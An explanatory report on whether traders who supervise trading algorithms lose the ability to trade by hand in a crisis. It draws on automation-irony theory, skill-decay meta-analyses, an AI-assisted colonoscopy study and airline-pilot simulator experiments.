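# Skill decay among traders who supervise algorithms, and their ability to trade by hand in a crisis

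## What does it mean for an algorithm's supervisor to trade by hand?

In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, currencies, bonds and other instruments, setting the price, size and timing of each order. When one of the first automated firms opened in 1989, as MacKenzie (2016) recounts in *A Material Political Economy*, people still did most financial trading with each other by telephone or face to face on trading floors. In the 1990s more people traded through screens and keyboards, and after 2000, programs spread quickly and came to dominate several large markets, including the US share market.

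Many of the people at trading desks are now algorithm supervisors, traders who mainly monitor, adjust and stop the programs that do what they once did themselves. Firms and regulators count on them to step in when a program fails, and the worry is that they may have lost the ability to do so after long years of watching (skill decay). Whether that worry is justified depends on what stepping in involves. Trading by hand means that a person decides the price, size and timing of each order and enters it by keyboard, telephone or voice. A takeover occurs when a person must do work that an algorithm was doing, because the algorithm has failed or withdrawn or because somebody has stopped it, and a good part of that work does not involve trading by hand.

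### The order book and the work that algorithms took over

An exchange keeps an order book for each instrument, a list of the bids to buy and offers to sell that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose the highest bid for a share is $50.00 and the lowest offer is $50.05. Anyone who wants to buy at once pays $50.05, and anyone who wants to sell at once gets $50.00. The five-cent difference is the spread. The other bids are at lower prices, so a large sale uses up the highest bids first and the price falls as it continues. Liquidity is how much a person can trade quickly without moving the price far.

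A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the spread between the two prices. On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), this was the specialist's job. Each stock had one specialist, who kept its order book, matched buyers with sellers, and could trade on his own account when there was no match. He had to keep trading orderly and continuous, even at a temporary loss. In return, he saw the whole order book, which outsiders could not.

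A market-making algorithm does similar work in stages. At Automated Trading Desk (ATD), the South Carolina firm whose history MacKenzie tells, one part of the system took in market data. Another predicted each share's price 30 seconds ahead, using information such as the size of the best bid relative to the best offer and the recent direction of prices. Other parts tracked the shares the firm had accumulated, chose an order based on that holding and the prediction, sent it, and cancelled old orders when necessary.

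People might have kept competing with such systems for longer if spreads had stayed wide. Until 2001 the smallest price step for US shares was a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents. Regulators then imposed pricing in cents, and the spread on most heavily traded shares fell to one cent. A market maker who bought and resold 1,000 shares at the narrowest spread had earned $62.50 and now earned $10. MacKenzie judges that human market making was no longer profitable at that rate. A supervisor who took over from the algorithm in such a share today would face the same small margin, however skilled he or she was.

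Execution algorithms, by contrast, handle investors' orders that are too big for the order book. A fund's trader used to telephone brokers, or feed the order into the market in pieces and judge how much the market could absorb. An execution algorithm splits the order into many small ones and trades them over time. Staff at the US securities regulator, the SEC (2014), distinguish such programs from high-frequency trading, the very fast, high-volume and highly automated kind that ATD pioneered.

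### Four kinds of supervisor

At a high-frequency firm, a supervisor mostly does software work. ATD's algorithms often came from staff who were both traders and programmers. While the programs run, somebody has to watch their orders, holdings and losses. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 19 July 2016, the trader in charge of the algorithm or a risk controller must do this, and the monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Even specialist firms differ in how much trading they leave to people. For *Why would you buy an electric car on Jetski Friday?* (2021), Souleles sat for four weeks in 2019 with seven market makers in options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. They priced options, managed their positions, watched data feeds, wrote code and argued aloud for most of the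 day about what a company was worth, so they were still practising much of what trading by hand involves.

On a bank's currency or bond desk, a pricing program continuously sends clients buying and selling prices. The supervisor watches the position that builds up from clients' trades, widens the spread before an economic announcement, and personally quotes prices by telephone or chat for amounts too large or bonds too rarely traded for the program. Currency desks also run execution algorithms. *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (Bank for International Settlements, 2020) links their growing use to the currency market's automation and its fragmentation across venues.

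A trader on a fund's execution desk receives orders from portfolio managers, picks an algorithm for each, sets its limits and follows its progress. The research firm Greenwich (2021) found that the most popular type among investors in US shares in 2020 was "implementation shortfall", which aims to trade close to the market price at the time the manager decided to trade. Another common type aims for the day's volume-weighted average price. This supervisor knows what the order is for and how urgent it is, but a broker often builds and runs the algorithm.

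On the NYSE floor, designated market makers, who succeeded the specialists, must quote prices and run auctions in their assigned stocks. Algorithms do much of the quoting between auctions, while the person on the floor watches the stocks, talks to brokers, and can intervene in the opening and closing auctions. This automation began under the specialists. *Job Insecurity for Traders*, from *Nerds on Wall Street*, quotes a rough estimate that keystrokes had fallen by more than half as programs took on routine market making.

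### Four tasks in a takeover

A supervisor has only seconds to **stop the algorithm and cancel its orders**. In the early 2000s, a young trader-programmer at ATD accidentally swapped a plus sign and a minus sign while updating an algorithm. The program was supposed to keep its shareholding near zero, but it doubled the holding again and again. He took 52 seconds to realise something was wrong and press the red button, and by then the firm had lost $3 million.

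To stop an algorithm, a supervisor needs familiarity with its normal behaviour, the authority to stop it, and a kill switch, which halts the algorithm and cancels its open orders at once. The supervisor doesn't need a view on what the price should be, but does need to know what else the switch will stop. If one program buys options and a second sells shares to offset the risk, stopping both leaves the firm's options unprotected. Some switches therefore let through orders that reduce risk, according to *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from FIA, the futures industry's trade body.

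**Finding out what position the firm holds.** A kill switch cancels orders that have not traded, but the firm still holds the shares it has already bought, and some orders will trade before the cancellation arrives. If the program is faulty, its own count may also be wrong. The supervisor can check the position by comparing the firm's records with an independent source, such as the exchange's near-instant report of each trade (a "drop copy"). European rules require a firm to be able to calculate its exposure in real time. With good systems the check takes a few minutes, but resolving mismatched records across several exchanges can take hours. This work is closer to bookkeeping than to trading, and operations staff may know more about it than the trader.

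**Reducing or hedging the position.** A hedge is a second position that gains when the first one loses. Reducing or hedging a position is trading by hand in the full sense, unless the supervisor can give the job to another algorithm that still works. The supervisor has to judge how much the market will absorb, which related instrument will move with the unwanted one, and whether the price on the screen makes sense. Traders call the practised, partly unspoken part of that judgement "market feel". The supervisor may have to place a first hedge within minutes, while selling a large holding can take the rest of the day.

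The European regulation requires firms to have "alternative arrangements" for managing outstanding orders and positions, and to train staff in them. Firms decide what those arrangements are. The regulation's list of what staff must know covers the systems, their monitoring and testing, the strategies and the law, but does not mention trading without the algorithm.

**Resuming quotes or client orders.** How soon trading must resume depends on the trader's obligations. A high-frequency firm with no duty to quote can stay out of the market for hours or days and lose only revenue. A fund's trader may have to finish an order by the close, a bank's client on the telephone expects a price within a minute or so, and an auction on the exchange floor takes place at a fixed time. Resuming by hand requires everything that reducing a position does, plus the capacity to handle many instruments at once.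 One person can quote only a handful of the hundreds of shares an algorithm may have been quoting. Restarting the program is often better, but the supervisor then needs to know whether the engineers have found the fault.

### A worked example

Suppose a market-making program normally holds fewer than 2,000 shares of a company, but a fault makes it keep buying until the trader stops it. The firm's screen shows 58,000 shares. The exchange's drop copy shows 60,000, because one last order for 2,000 traded before the cancellation arrived. At $50.00 a share, the firm holds $3 million of stock it didn't intend to buy.

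The order book holds bids for 2,000 shares at $50.00, 3,000 at $49.95, 5,000 at $49.90, 10,000 at $49.80, 15,000 at $49.60 and 25,000 at $49.30. Selling all 60,000 shares at once would use up these bids and bring in $26,150 less than selling every share at $50.00. The first 20,000 shares account for only $2,650 of that shortfall.

So the trader might sell 20,000 shares immediately and hedge the other 40,000, worth $2 million, by selling the same value of futures on a share index. If the share then falls by 1 per cent along with the whole market, the firm loses $20,000 on the shares and gains about as much on the futures. The hedge would not cover losses from bad news about the company alone. Selling the remainder at 500 shares a minute takes 80 minutes, which gives new bids time to arrive.

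This plan assumes that $50.00 is a real price. The program's own purchases may have pushed the share up from $49.00, in which case the bids will fall back towards that price once the buying stops. The trader would then get about $49.00 each for the last 40,000 shares by selling them slowly, against an average of $49.41 if the trader had sold them at once with the rest. The order book doesn't show whether the program moved the price. A trader who has dealt in the share every day has some chance of telling, but one who has only watched a program trade it may have less.

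### Three events that call for a takeover

In the example, the firm's own algorithm malfunctioned while the rest of the market kept trading. This is the easiest case for anyone who has to sell, because other firms are still bidding and a broker's execution algorithm could do the selling. The danger comes before the malfunctioning algorithm is stopped. ATD once had controls that would have halted the doubling early, but it had removed them to make its systems faster.

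The problem is different when other firms' algorithms withdraw, because the supervisor's own program may be working perfectly but have hardly anyone to trade with. The rules often allow firms to withdraw. Min and Borch (2022) report in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* that the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required market makers in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and that CME Amsterdam, another exchange, added an exemption for extreme volatility. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) cites studies in which algorithms improved liquidity in normal conditions but some types made periods of stress worse. In the worked example, the bids at $49.80 and below might vanish, leaving buyers for only 10,000 of the 60,000 shares. The trader would have to telephone investors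 and quote a price for the rest.

A venue or data feed can also fail, and the supervisor may then be unable to see the market or trade in it. Such faults can also lead firms to withdraw from the market. During the flash crash of May 2010, when prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, late data from the NYSE led many firms' programs to pause.

The answer to "can they still trade by hand?" changes with the task and with the event:

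| Task | Own algorithm malfunctions | Other firms' algorithms withdraw | Venue or data feed goes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and cancel | Yes, if the switch works; seconds count | Yes, but staying in at a wider spread may be better | Perhaps not; the exchange may have to cancel the orders |
| Find the position | Yes, from outside records | Yes, usually from the firm's own records | Only in part until the connection returns |
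| Reduce or hedge | Usually, at a moderate cost | Only with market feel and willing counterparties | Not on that venue; perhaps elsewhere or by telephone |
| Resume | Rarely at the algorithm's speed and spread | Yes, for a few instruments at wide spreads | Only where another venue or the telephone will serve |

In one outage, a firm's staff had to do some of these tasks but not others. Tyler Capital, a London high-frequency firm that Min and Borch studied, kept its trading computers beside the exchange's in Illinois. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both transatlantic cables that the London staff used to monitor them. The program kept trading, but the staff could no longer monitor it closely. The head of trading switched to a manual monitoring tool that the exchange supplied, judged it too slow, and used the kill switch. Min and Borch put the delay at almost 30 minutes, and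 think that most firms would have acted much faster if the trading system itself had failed. The network came back after about twelve hours, and the staff then checked every order against the records. The firm had stayed out of the affected market in the meantime, so the outage did not test whether its staff could trade there by hand.

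## Why would supervising an algorithm weaken trading skill?

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described what happens to workers in industrial plants when a machine takes over their work and they stay on to watch it. She based her argument on other researchers' studies of plant operators, not on an experiment of her own, and most of its steps also apply to traders who supervise algorithms.

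### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who regard people as slow and unreliable automate as much of the work as they can. The operator does whatever the designers could not automate. In practice this means watching the system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling a more experienced colleague.

Studies of vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor something for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so operators have to rely on alarms to alert them to most problems. An operator also cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because it works faster than a person and takes more factors into account. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. A trader whose program sends orders faster than anyone can read them is in the same position.

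Taking over from an algorithm requires manual skill, which fades without use. For example, an experienced operator can change the temperature in a tank smoothly with very few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. According to Bainbridge, the judgement of how much to do and when fades especially quickly, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. If the temperature then behaves oddly after a correction, such a person can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy. A trader selling a large holding by hand has the same problem. If the price drops after the first sale, either the market is falling or the order was too big, and the right size for the next order depends on which it was.

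Knowledge of the process fades too. People recall facts more easily if they use them often, and Bainbridge argued that operators develop knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching alone does not replace that practice. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later recruits could not be expected to have.

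The operator has to take over when something is already wrong and the usual actions may not work. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but disuse has weakened those skills, and correcting clumsy actions adds to the workload.

How much this matters depends on what happens if everything stops. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended doing it automatically. A high-frequency firm can come close to that with its kill switch, so the argument applies more strongly to a bank trader with clients on the telephone. It also depends on how often people intervene. Operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice, but operators of the most reliable systems rarely have to do anything, so Bainbridge thought those systems might need the most spending on training.

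### Out of practice or out of touch

A takeover can go badly because the trader is out of practice or, separately, because she doesn't know what has been happening. A bond trader who returns to her desk after a year in another department can catch up by spending half an hour reading through the morning's trades and news, but she still needs to practise. Her colleague is in practice because he quoted bonds by hand all last week, but today he has been answering emails while the pricing program ran. If the program stops, he will not know why it holds its current positions or which clients have been selling. He needs time to catch up, or a screen that brings him up to date quickly.

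Bainbridge explained that supervisors are out of touch because they lack the mental picture that operators build while running a process by hand. That picture consists mostly of predictions and decisions operators have already made from the raw readings, for example that a tank will be full in ten minutes. A trader's might include that a pension fund has been selling since ten o'clock and probably has more to sell. The picture takes time to build, so operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to act within a minute will have very little of this picture to work from.

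Experimenters can study this without waiting for years of disuse by letting people work with an automatic aid for a while and then taking it away. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues expect that the more of a task a machine does (its "degree of automation", or DOA), the better the results will be while it works and the worse they will be when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls harder.

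Their evidence comes from a meta-analysis, published in 2014, that statistically pooled 18 experiments. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the versions of each system from least to most automated and calculated how closely that order matched the order of people's results. A correlation of +1 would mean that more automation always went with better results, and −1 that it always went with worse ones. The average correlation was +0.51 while the automation worked. Nine experiments also tested people who had to do the task by hand again after a breakdown, and there the average was −0.34. Five of the nine showed a loss. People also tended to know less about the state of the system when more of the task was automated.

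The losses were most consistent where the machine went beyond gathering and interpreting information and helped choose the action. In experiments that compared systems that did this with systems that did not, the rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although the figure seems to rest on only two experiments. Trading algorithms go further than helping, since they choose the order and send it. But rank correlations do not show how much worse people became. Most of the participants were also students, and they had gone without manual control only for the length of an experiment, so the results are weak evidence of what ten years of supervision does to a professional.

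In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack model on expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. Crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation coped no worse, and by the researchers' measure they were more aware of the plant's condition. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and doubted whether anyone could use experimental data to predict performance in complex systems.

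Wickens and colleagues replied that the valve had failed but the automated procedure system had kept working, so the crews never had to do without it. They also objected that the awareness test covered which readings were important but not their values, that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a difference, and that the study did not measure routine performance for comparison. The operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues were defending their own model, but their objection about the valve is a good one, and they accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

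A stuck valve in a plant whose procedure system still works resembles a market in which other firms' algorithms withdraw while the supervisor's own screens and programs keep running. More automation might do no harm in that case, and might even help by leaving the trader free to think. The breakdowns in the 2014 meta-analysis are more like a fault in the supervisor's own algorithm. There is reasonable laboratory evidence of a loss after that kind of fault, but much less evidence from experts at work.

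### How quickly unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 results from people tested after training and again after a period without practice. It expressed the loss as a standardised effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around the average).

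Suppose that freshly trained people average 80 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A year later, without practice, they average 67.2. The effect size, *d*, is (67.2 − 80) / 10, or −1.28. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after a year without practice does worse than about 90 per cent of the freshly trained group. People still keep 84 per cent of their points, so they have not lost 90 per cent of the skill. If the standard deviation had been 5, the same *d* would have meant an average of 73.6.

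The figure of −1.28 for more than a year without practice comes from Arthur and colleagues' detailed results and rests on only three data points. Their abstract gives −1.4 for the same period, but that matches their detailed result for three to six months. They also write that after a year the average participant was performing at less than 92 per cent of his or her earlier level. This looks like a slip, because an effect size of −1.4 means that the typical person out of practice performs worse than about 92 per cent of freshly trained people, which is a much bigger loss.

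Losses were generally larger after longer gaps, but they didn't grow steadily. The average was −1.03 for gaps of one to seven days and −0.65 for gaps of one to three months, presumably because different studies used different tasks. After a small correction for sample size, the average loss was −1.15 for cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and −0.75 for physical ones. A typical rusty person would do worse than about 87 per cent of the freshly trained group on the cognitive tasks and about 77 per cent on the physical ones. Some of this difference may come from scoring, because tests of accuracy showed much larger losses than tests of speed, and researchers scored accuracy in 95 of the 109 cognitive results but only 50 of the 69 physical ones.

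A newer meta-analysis by Tatel and Ackerman, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers far more data, with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, but only for skills that involve movement. For each month without use, the loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations on measures of accuracy and by 0.06 on measures of speed and on mixed measures of both. People had lost half their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

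Even this larger collection has few long gaps in practice. The doctoral research behind it, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), covers 493 periods without practice. Nearly half were shorter than a week, and only 29 were longer than six months. Tatel also repeated the 1998 analysis using only skills that involve movement. For accuracy, the loss within the first week shrank from about −1.0 to −0.13, while the loss after more than a year grew to −2.51, based on seven data points. So a physical skill may hold up well for a few days or weeks and still decline badly over a year.

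These rates probably overstate what happens to an experienced trader. Many of the experiments stopped training as soon as participants had performed the task once without a mistake, but practice beyond that point slows forgetting. A trader who dealt by hand for ten years before the algorithm arrived has had a great deal of this extra practice. Supervisors also rarely stop trading by hand altogether. But the experiments usually tested people in the same conditions in which they had learned, and a crisis changes the conditions. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of −2.07 where conditions had changed, against −0.94 where they had stayed the same, though the first figure comes from only four results.

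A medical study comes closer to the trader's situation, because its subjects were experts who kept doing their job while a machine helped with part of it. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on colonoscopy video. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The confidence interval for the six-point fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

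The study was observational, so something else may have changed too. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a fall. But the centres carried out nearly twice as many examinations in the later period, counting those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors might miss more. Three months is also very little time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill, especially as they still handled the instrument themselves. If the AI was responsible, a change in habits seems more likely. Doctors used to a mark on the screen may have searched less carefully when there was none. A trader who relies on alerts could develop the same habit without forgetting anything about trading.

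### What this predicts for five trading skills

Trading by hand draws on at least five skills: entering orders, pricing, tracking the position, diagnosing problems, and having a feel for the market. None of the studies above included traders, so what follows is a prediction that research on trading desks could overturn.

Order entry should be the easiest to recover. It is the only one of the five that clearly fits Tatel's definition of a procedural skill, which requires movement. In the pooled figures, accuracy fades sooner than speed, so a rusty trader might type nearly as fast as before but enter the wrong size or press "buy" for "sell". Relearning should be quick, because in early studies people regained a skill in less time than they had first needed to learn it. Tatel describes one such study, in which a researcher learned to type in five months of daily practice, then tested how fast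 he could relearn it after 25 years without practice and again after 50. The greater danger is an emergency screen that the trader has never used, because he would have to learn it from scratch.

Pricing by hand means working out what an instrument is worth from related prices and recent trades, then adjusting for the size of the order and for what the firm already holds. This is a cognitive skill, so the 1998 results predict a larger loss than for order entry. Traders should remember the principles longer than the size of the adjustments. A trader will still know that a client selling five times the usual quantity should get a lower price, but may no longer know how much lower. Bainbridge expected this sort of fine adjustment to be lost early. How much practice traders get depends on the desk. A bank's bond trader who still quotes large trades by telephone practises pricing every day, as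 did the options market makers whom Souleles watched, but a supervisor at a high-frequency firm may never price a trade by hand.

Traders keep track of a position mostly by staying involved in trading it. Those who trade by hand know what they hold because they decided on each purchase and sale and remember the reasons, whereas supervisors read the total from a screen. In the first minutes after taking over from an algorithm, even very experienced supervisors are therefore likely to do worse than someone who has been trading all morning, then improve as they learn more about the position. The quarter to half an hour that plant operators allowed themselves is a rough guide at best, since a good display could shorten it. If the display is wrong, as in the earlier worked example, supervisors have no count of their own to check it against.

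Supervision may strengthen a trader's ability to diagnose common faults. People who deal with alerts, late data and rejected orders every day get practice and feedback, so they probably recognise these faults faster than a manual trader would. Supervision may not help as much with rare faults. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing problem by compensating for it until it is too late. In a thinning market, an execution algorithm could do this by sending smaller and smaller orders, so that the price it gets still looks normal. The supervisor might notice nothing until the order is badly behind schedule, whereas a person placing those orders would have noticed the change much earlier.

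Market feel is the hardest skill to predict, because no experiment in these meta-analyses measured anything quite like it. Arthur and colleagues left perceptual skills, the ability to tell patterns apart by sight, largely to future research. If Bainbridge is right that this kind of knowledge comes only from acting and seeing the result, supervisors should lose some of it, since they no longer find out each day whether their own judgement of a price was right. They still watch prices for hours, which must preserve part of it. But they may also be out of touch with the current market, and market feel requires a sense of what is happening that morning as well as a memory of how markets behave. The market may also have changed since they last traded by hand, which studies of forgetting do not cover because their tasks stayed the same. A trader who last made markets by hand in 2000 may remember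 perfectly well how other people traded then, but that memory could mislead them in a market where programs place most of the orders.

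## What have pilots lost under autopilot, and does the comparison fit traders?

Airline pilots have supervised automation for longer than most traders. Electronic displays reached airliners in the late 1970s, and flight management computers and electronic controls followed by the late 1980s. *Automation in the air dulls pilot skill* (Lowy, 2011) reported that safety and industry officials feared that pilots who had lost their hands-on instincts would have more fatal accidents. Researchers can test for this loss of skill in a simulator by switching off the automation and counting how often a pilot strays beyond fixed limits. Markets are much harder to simulate because other traders react to every order, so there is more direct evidence about pilots than about traders.

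### Sixteen pilots without their automation

A modern airliner automates flying in layers. The autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets engine power. The flight director calculates and displays how the aircraft should turn or climb, so a pilot flying by hand only has to follow a marker. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft along it and steers to each point in turn. An alerting system reports faulty instruments.

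In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) gradually removed these layers of automation as 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They wanted to separate hand-eye skills (scanning the instruments and moving the controls) from cognitive skills such as tracking the aircraft's position, planning the next step and diagnosing faults. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, almost three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. All remembered thorough early training in flying on basic instruments. Eleven sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay in practice, but only two also switched off the flight director. None still practised navigating by radio beacon alone, which is how pilots navigate without the computer.

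The simulated flights went to Memphis, an airport new to most of the pilots. A co-pilot who worked for the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but did not point out mistakes.

The pilots flew fairly well by hand. The test covered an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot gives up the landing and climbs away. The researchers recorded an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the needle that shows the course reached the end of its scale. The pilots made errors on 19 of 336 assignments (6 per cent) with the flight director on, and on 34 of 336 (10 per cent) without it. The few who drifted off the radio beam that guides aircraft to the runway noticed quickly and broke off the landing. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact but somewhat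 rusty.

Speed was the weak point. On arrival, the seven speed errors without the flight director averaged 42 knots, against 15 knots for the eleven errors with it. For the missed approach, the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which condition was worse. According to the text, pilots made significantly more speed errors with the flight director on, but the table shows errors on 2 of 32 assignments with it and 12 of 32 without it. The size of the difference is the same in both, since the text's odds ratio of 9 matches the table's figures (12/20 divided by 2/30). The table's direction is more plausible, because it has pilots doing worse when they have less help.

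Navigation went much worse. With beacons, a pilot has to follow the aircraft's progress closely and reset the equipment at each point on the route. Only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without any error on the researchers' list. Seven misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot who can't see the runway must give up the landing. Four of them had not set the final course printed on the chart and flew at least two nautical miles to one side of the point. The other three announced it at least three nautical miles too early or too late. Six pilots flew the wrong heading after giving up the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

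The pilots still knew how to use the beacons, since 15 tuned the station correctly and 15 found their way to it. But they lost track of where they were in the procedure and what came next. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

The researchers also switched off the alerting system without telling the pilots, and introduced three instrument faults. Two of the faults affected only the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator, so other instruments in the cockpit were still correct. The third, a blockage in the air-pressure system, made every airspeed reading wrong.

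| Number of pilots, out of 16, who | Slow altimeter | Skewed heading indicator | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Strayed from the altitude or heading, or reached a stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault, but most still didn't handle it correctly. All five who didn't check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude, and so did seven of the eleven who did check. When the airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots let the aircraft slow down until the control column shook, a warning that the wings are about to stop producing enough lift. In response to the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots had at most two warnings, and the other half had between 4 and 13. Fifteen pilots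 worked out what was wrong, so either they did so too late or they still didn't know how to respond.

Seven pilots said that their airlines' refresher courses at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three faults no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that such courses rehearse only a few familiar failures.

### Wandering minds, and the limits of the experiment

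About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, thinking ahead, or thinking about something unrelated to the flight. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, 12 per cent when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7 per cent when they flew by hand without it. In the navigation test, the figure fell from 20 per cent with the flight management computer to 5 per cent without it.

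Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56. Squared, this gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 30 per cent. The correlation between mind-wandering over the whole session and the number of stall warnings was higher, at 0.76. Mind-wandering did not correlate significantly with hand-flying errors. Casner and colleagues' explanation is that some pilots use the time that automation frees to follow the flight, which keeps their cognitive skills in use, while others leave the flight to the computer and lose the habit.

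That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. It had only 16 participants, so the true correlation for navigation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. A tired or careless pilot might both daydream and make mistakes without having forgotten anything. The researchers also measured thoughts and errors on the same day, so they could not observe how years of inattention affect a skill.

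The study has other limits. The pilots volunteered, and confident pilots may be more likely to do so. Nobody had tested them before they moved to automated aircraft, and there was no comparison group that still navigated by beacon, so the errors can't all be put down to lost skill. Many pilots in the 1960s might also have failed to cope with false airspeed readings. On a real flight, an ordinary co-pilot would have caught some of the mistakes. On the other hand, these pilots knew from the start of the navigation test that they would have to manage without the computer. They were out of practice but knew what was happening, and they would probably have done worse in a sudden takeover.

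An older experiment has the baseline that this one lacks. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), in *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills*, trained two groups in an aircraft simulator, one for twice as long as the other, and tested both again after four months. Both groups had forgotten many of the procedural steps that a pilot must carry out in order. Their control of the aircraft had declined significantly in only a few respects, and never by enough to matter operationally. The subjects were not airline veterans, and they had stopped practising altogether, whereas airline pilots work with the automation every week. Even so, the experiment suggests, as Casner and colleagues' results do, that pilots' cognitive skills are weaker than their manual ones.

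Some recent works cite the 2014 study for a rate of forgetting, but the study couldn't measure one because it tested each pilot only once. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, credits it with a decline of about 30 per cent in cognitive skills over four months without practice. He models skill as falling exponentially and sets the lowest acceptable level at 80 per cent of the original. At that rate of decline, a pilot would drop below the acceptable level after about two and a half months. This could persuade an airline to retrain its pilots five times a year based on a figure that the study didn't measure.

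*The enrichment paradox* (2026) makes a similar mistake. It credits Casner and Schooler with finding that 38 per cent of pilots failed basic awareness tasks after prolonged use of the autopilot, and derives a forgetting rate of 0.002 per month. The percentage matches the six of 16 pilots who flew the wrong heading after the missed approach, but a monthly rate can't be calculated from a single test. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) fits a smooth curve to the 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues. On that curve, half of the eventual loss occurs within about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. But the underlying data come from many kinds of task, and the losses did not grow steadily with time, so these half-lives are too precise to apply to pilots, let alone traders.

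### Hand-flying under closer measurement

Casner and colleagues recorded only large errors. Researchers who measured hand-flying in finer detail found clearer signs of decline, though mainly among pilots who had flown little by hand in recent weeks.

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots in a simulator and published the main results with three colleagues in 2010. The pilots flew an approach by hand in cloud and a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. None had failed the annual licence check they had just completed, but an examiner rated 22 per cent as merely tolerable, meaning their flying was not necessarily dangerous but was no example to others. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and agreed on 15.

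Ebbatson also asked how many approaches the pilots had flown by hand in the past month. The average was three, with a range of none to ten. Those who had flown more kept a steadier airspeed, with a correlation of −0.44 after allowing for total flying hours, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in steadiness. Total flying hours did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance. Pilots who had spent more of their careers in less automated aircraft moved the controls somewhat differently, but did not track the assigned path or speed any better.

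Ebbatson compared recent practice with dozens of measures, so chance would produce a few correlations of this kind, but it is unlikely to explain all twelve that were statistically significant, since they all pointed the same way. It is harder to settle whether practice improves skill, because good pilots may choose to fly by hand more often. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* also describes a possible vicious circle in which pilots with few chances to fly by hand lose confidence, leave the automation on and get even less practice.

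*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul Airbus captains with 30 short-haul Airbus first officers. The researchers chose all but two of the pilots at random, and the airline scheduled the simulator sessions as part of normal duties, which reduced the problem of relying on volunteers. The captains averaged 15,000 flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the past 30 days. The first officers had fewer than 3,400 hours but averaged 16.6 landings. Near the end of a simulated flight to Munich, the autopilot failed, and the pilot had to follow the runway's guide beam by hand.

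Licensing standards allow a deviation of one dot on the cockpit display. Seven of the 27 captains and two of the 30 first officers exceeded that limit. The captains' typical deviation from the beam was more than twice that of the first officers. But the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew the A340, which is over four times as heavy as the first officers' A320, so lack of practice was not the only difference between the groups.

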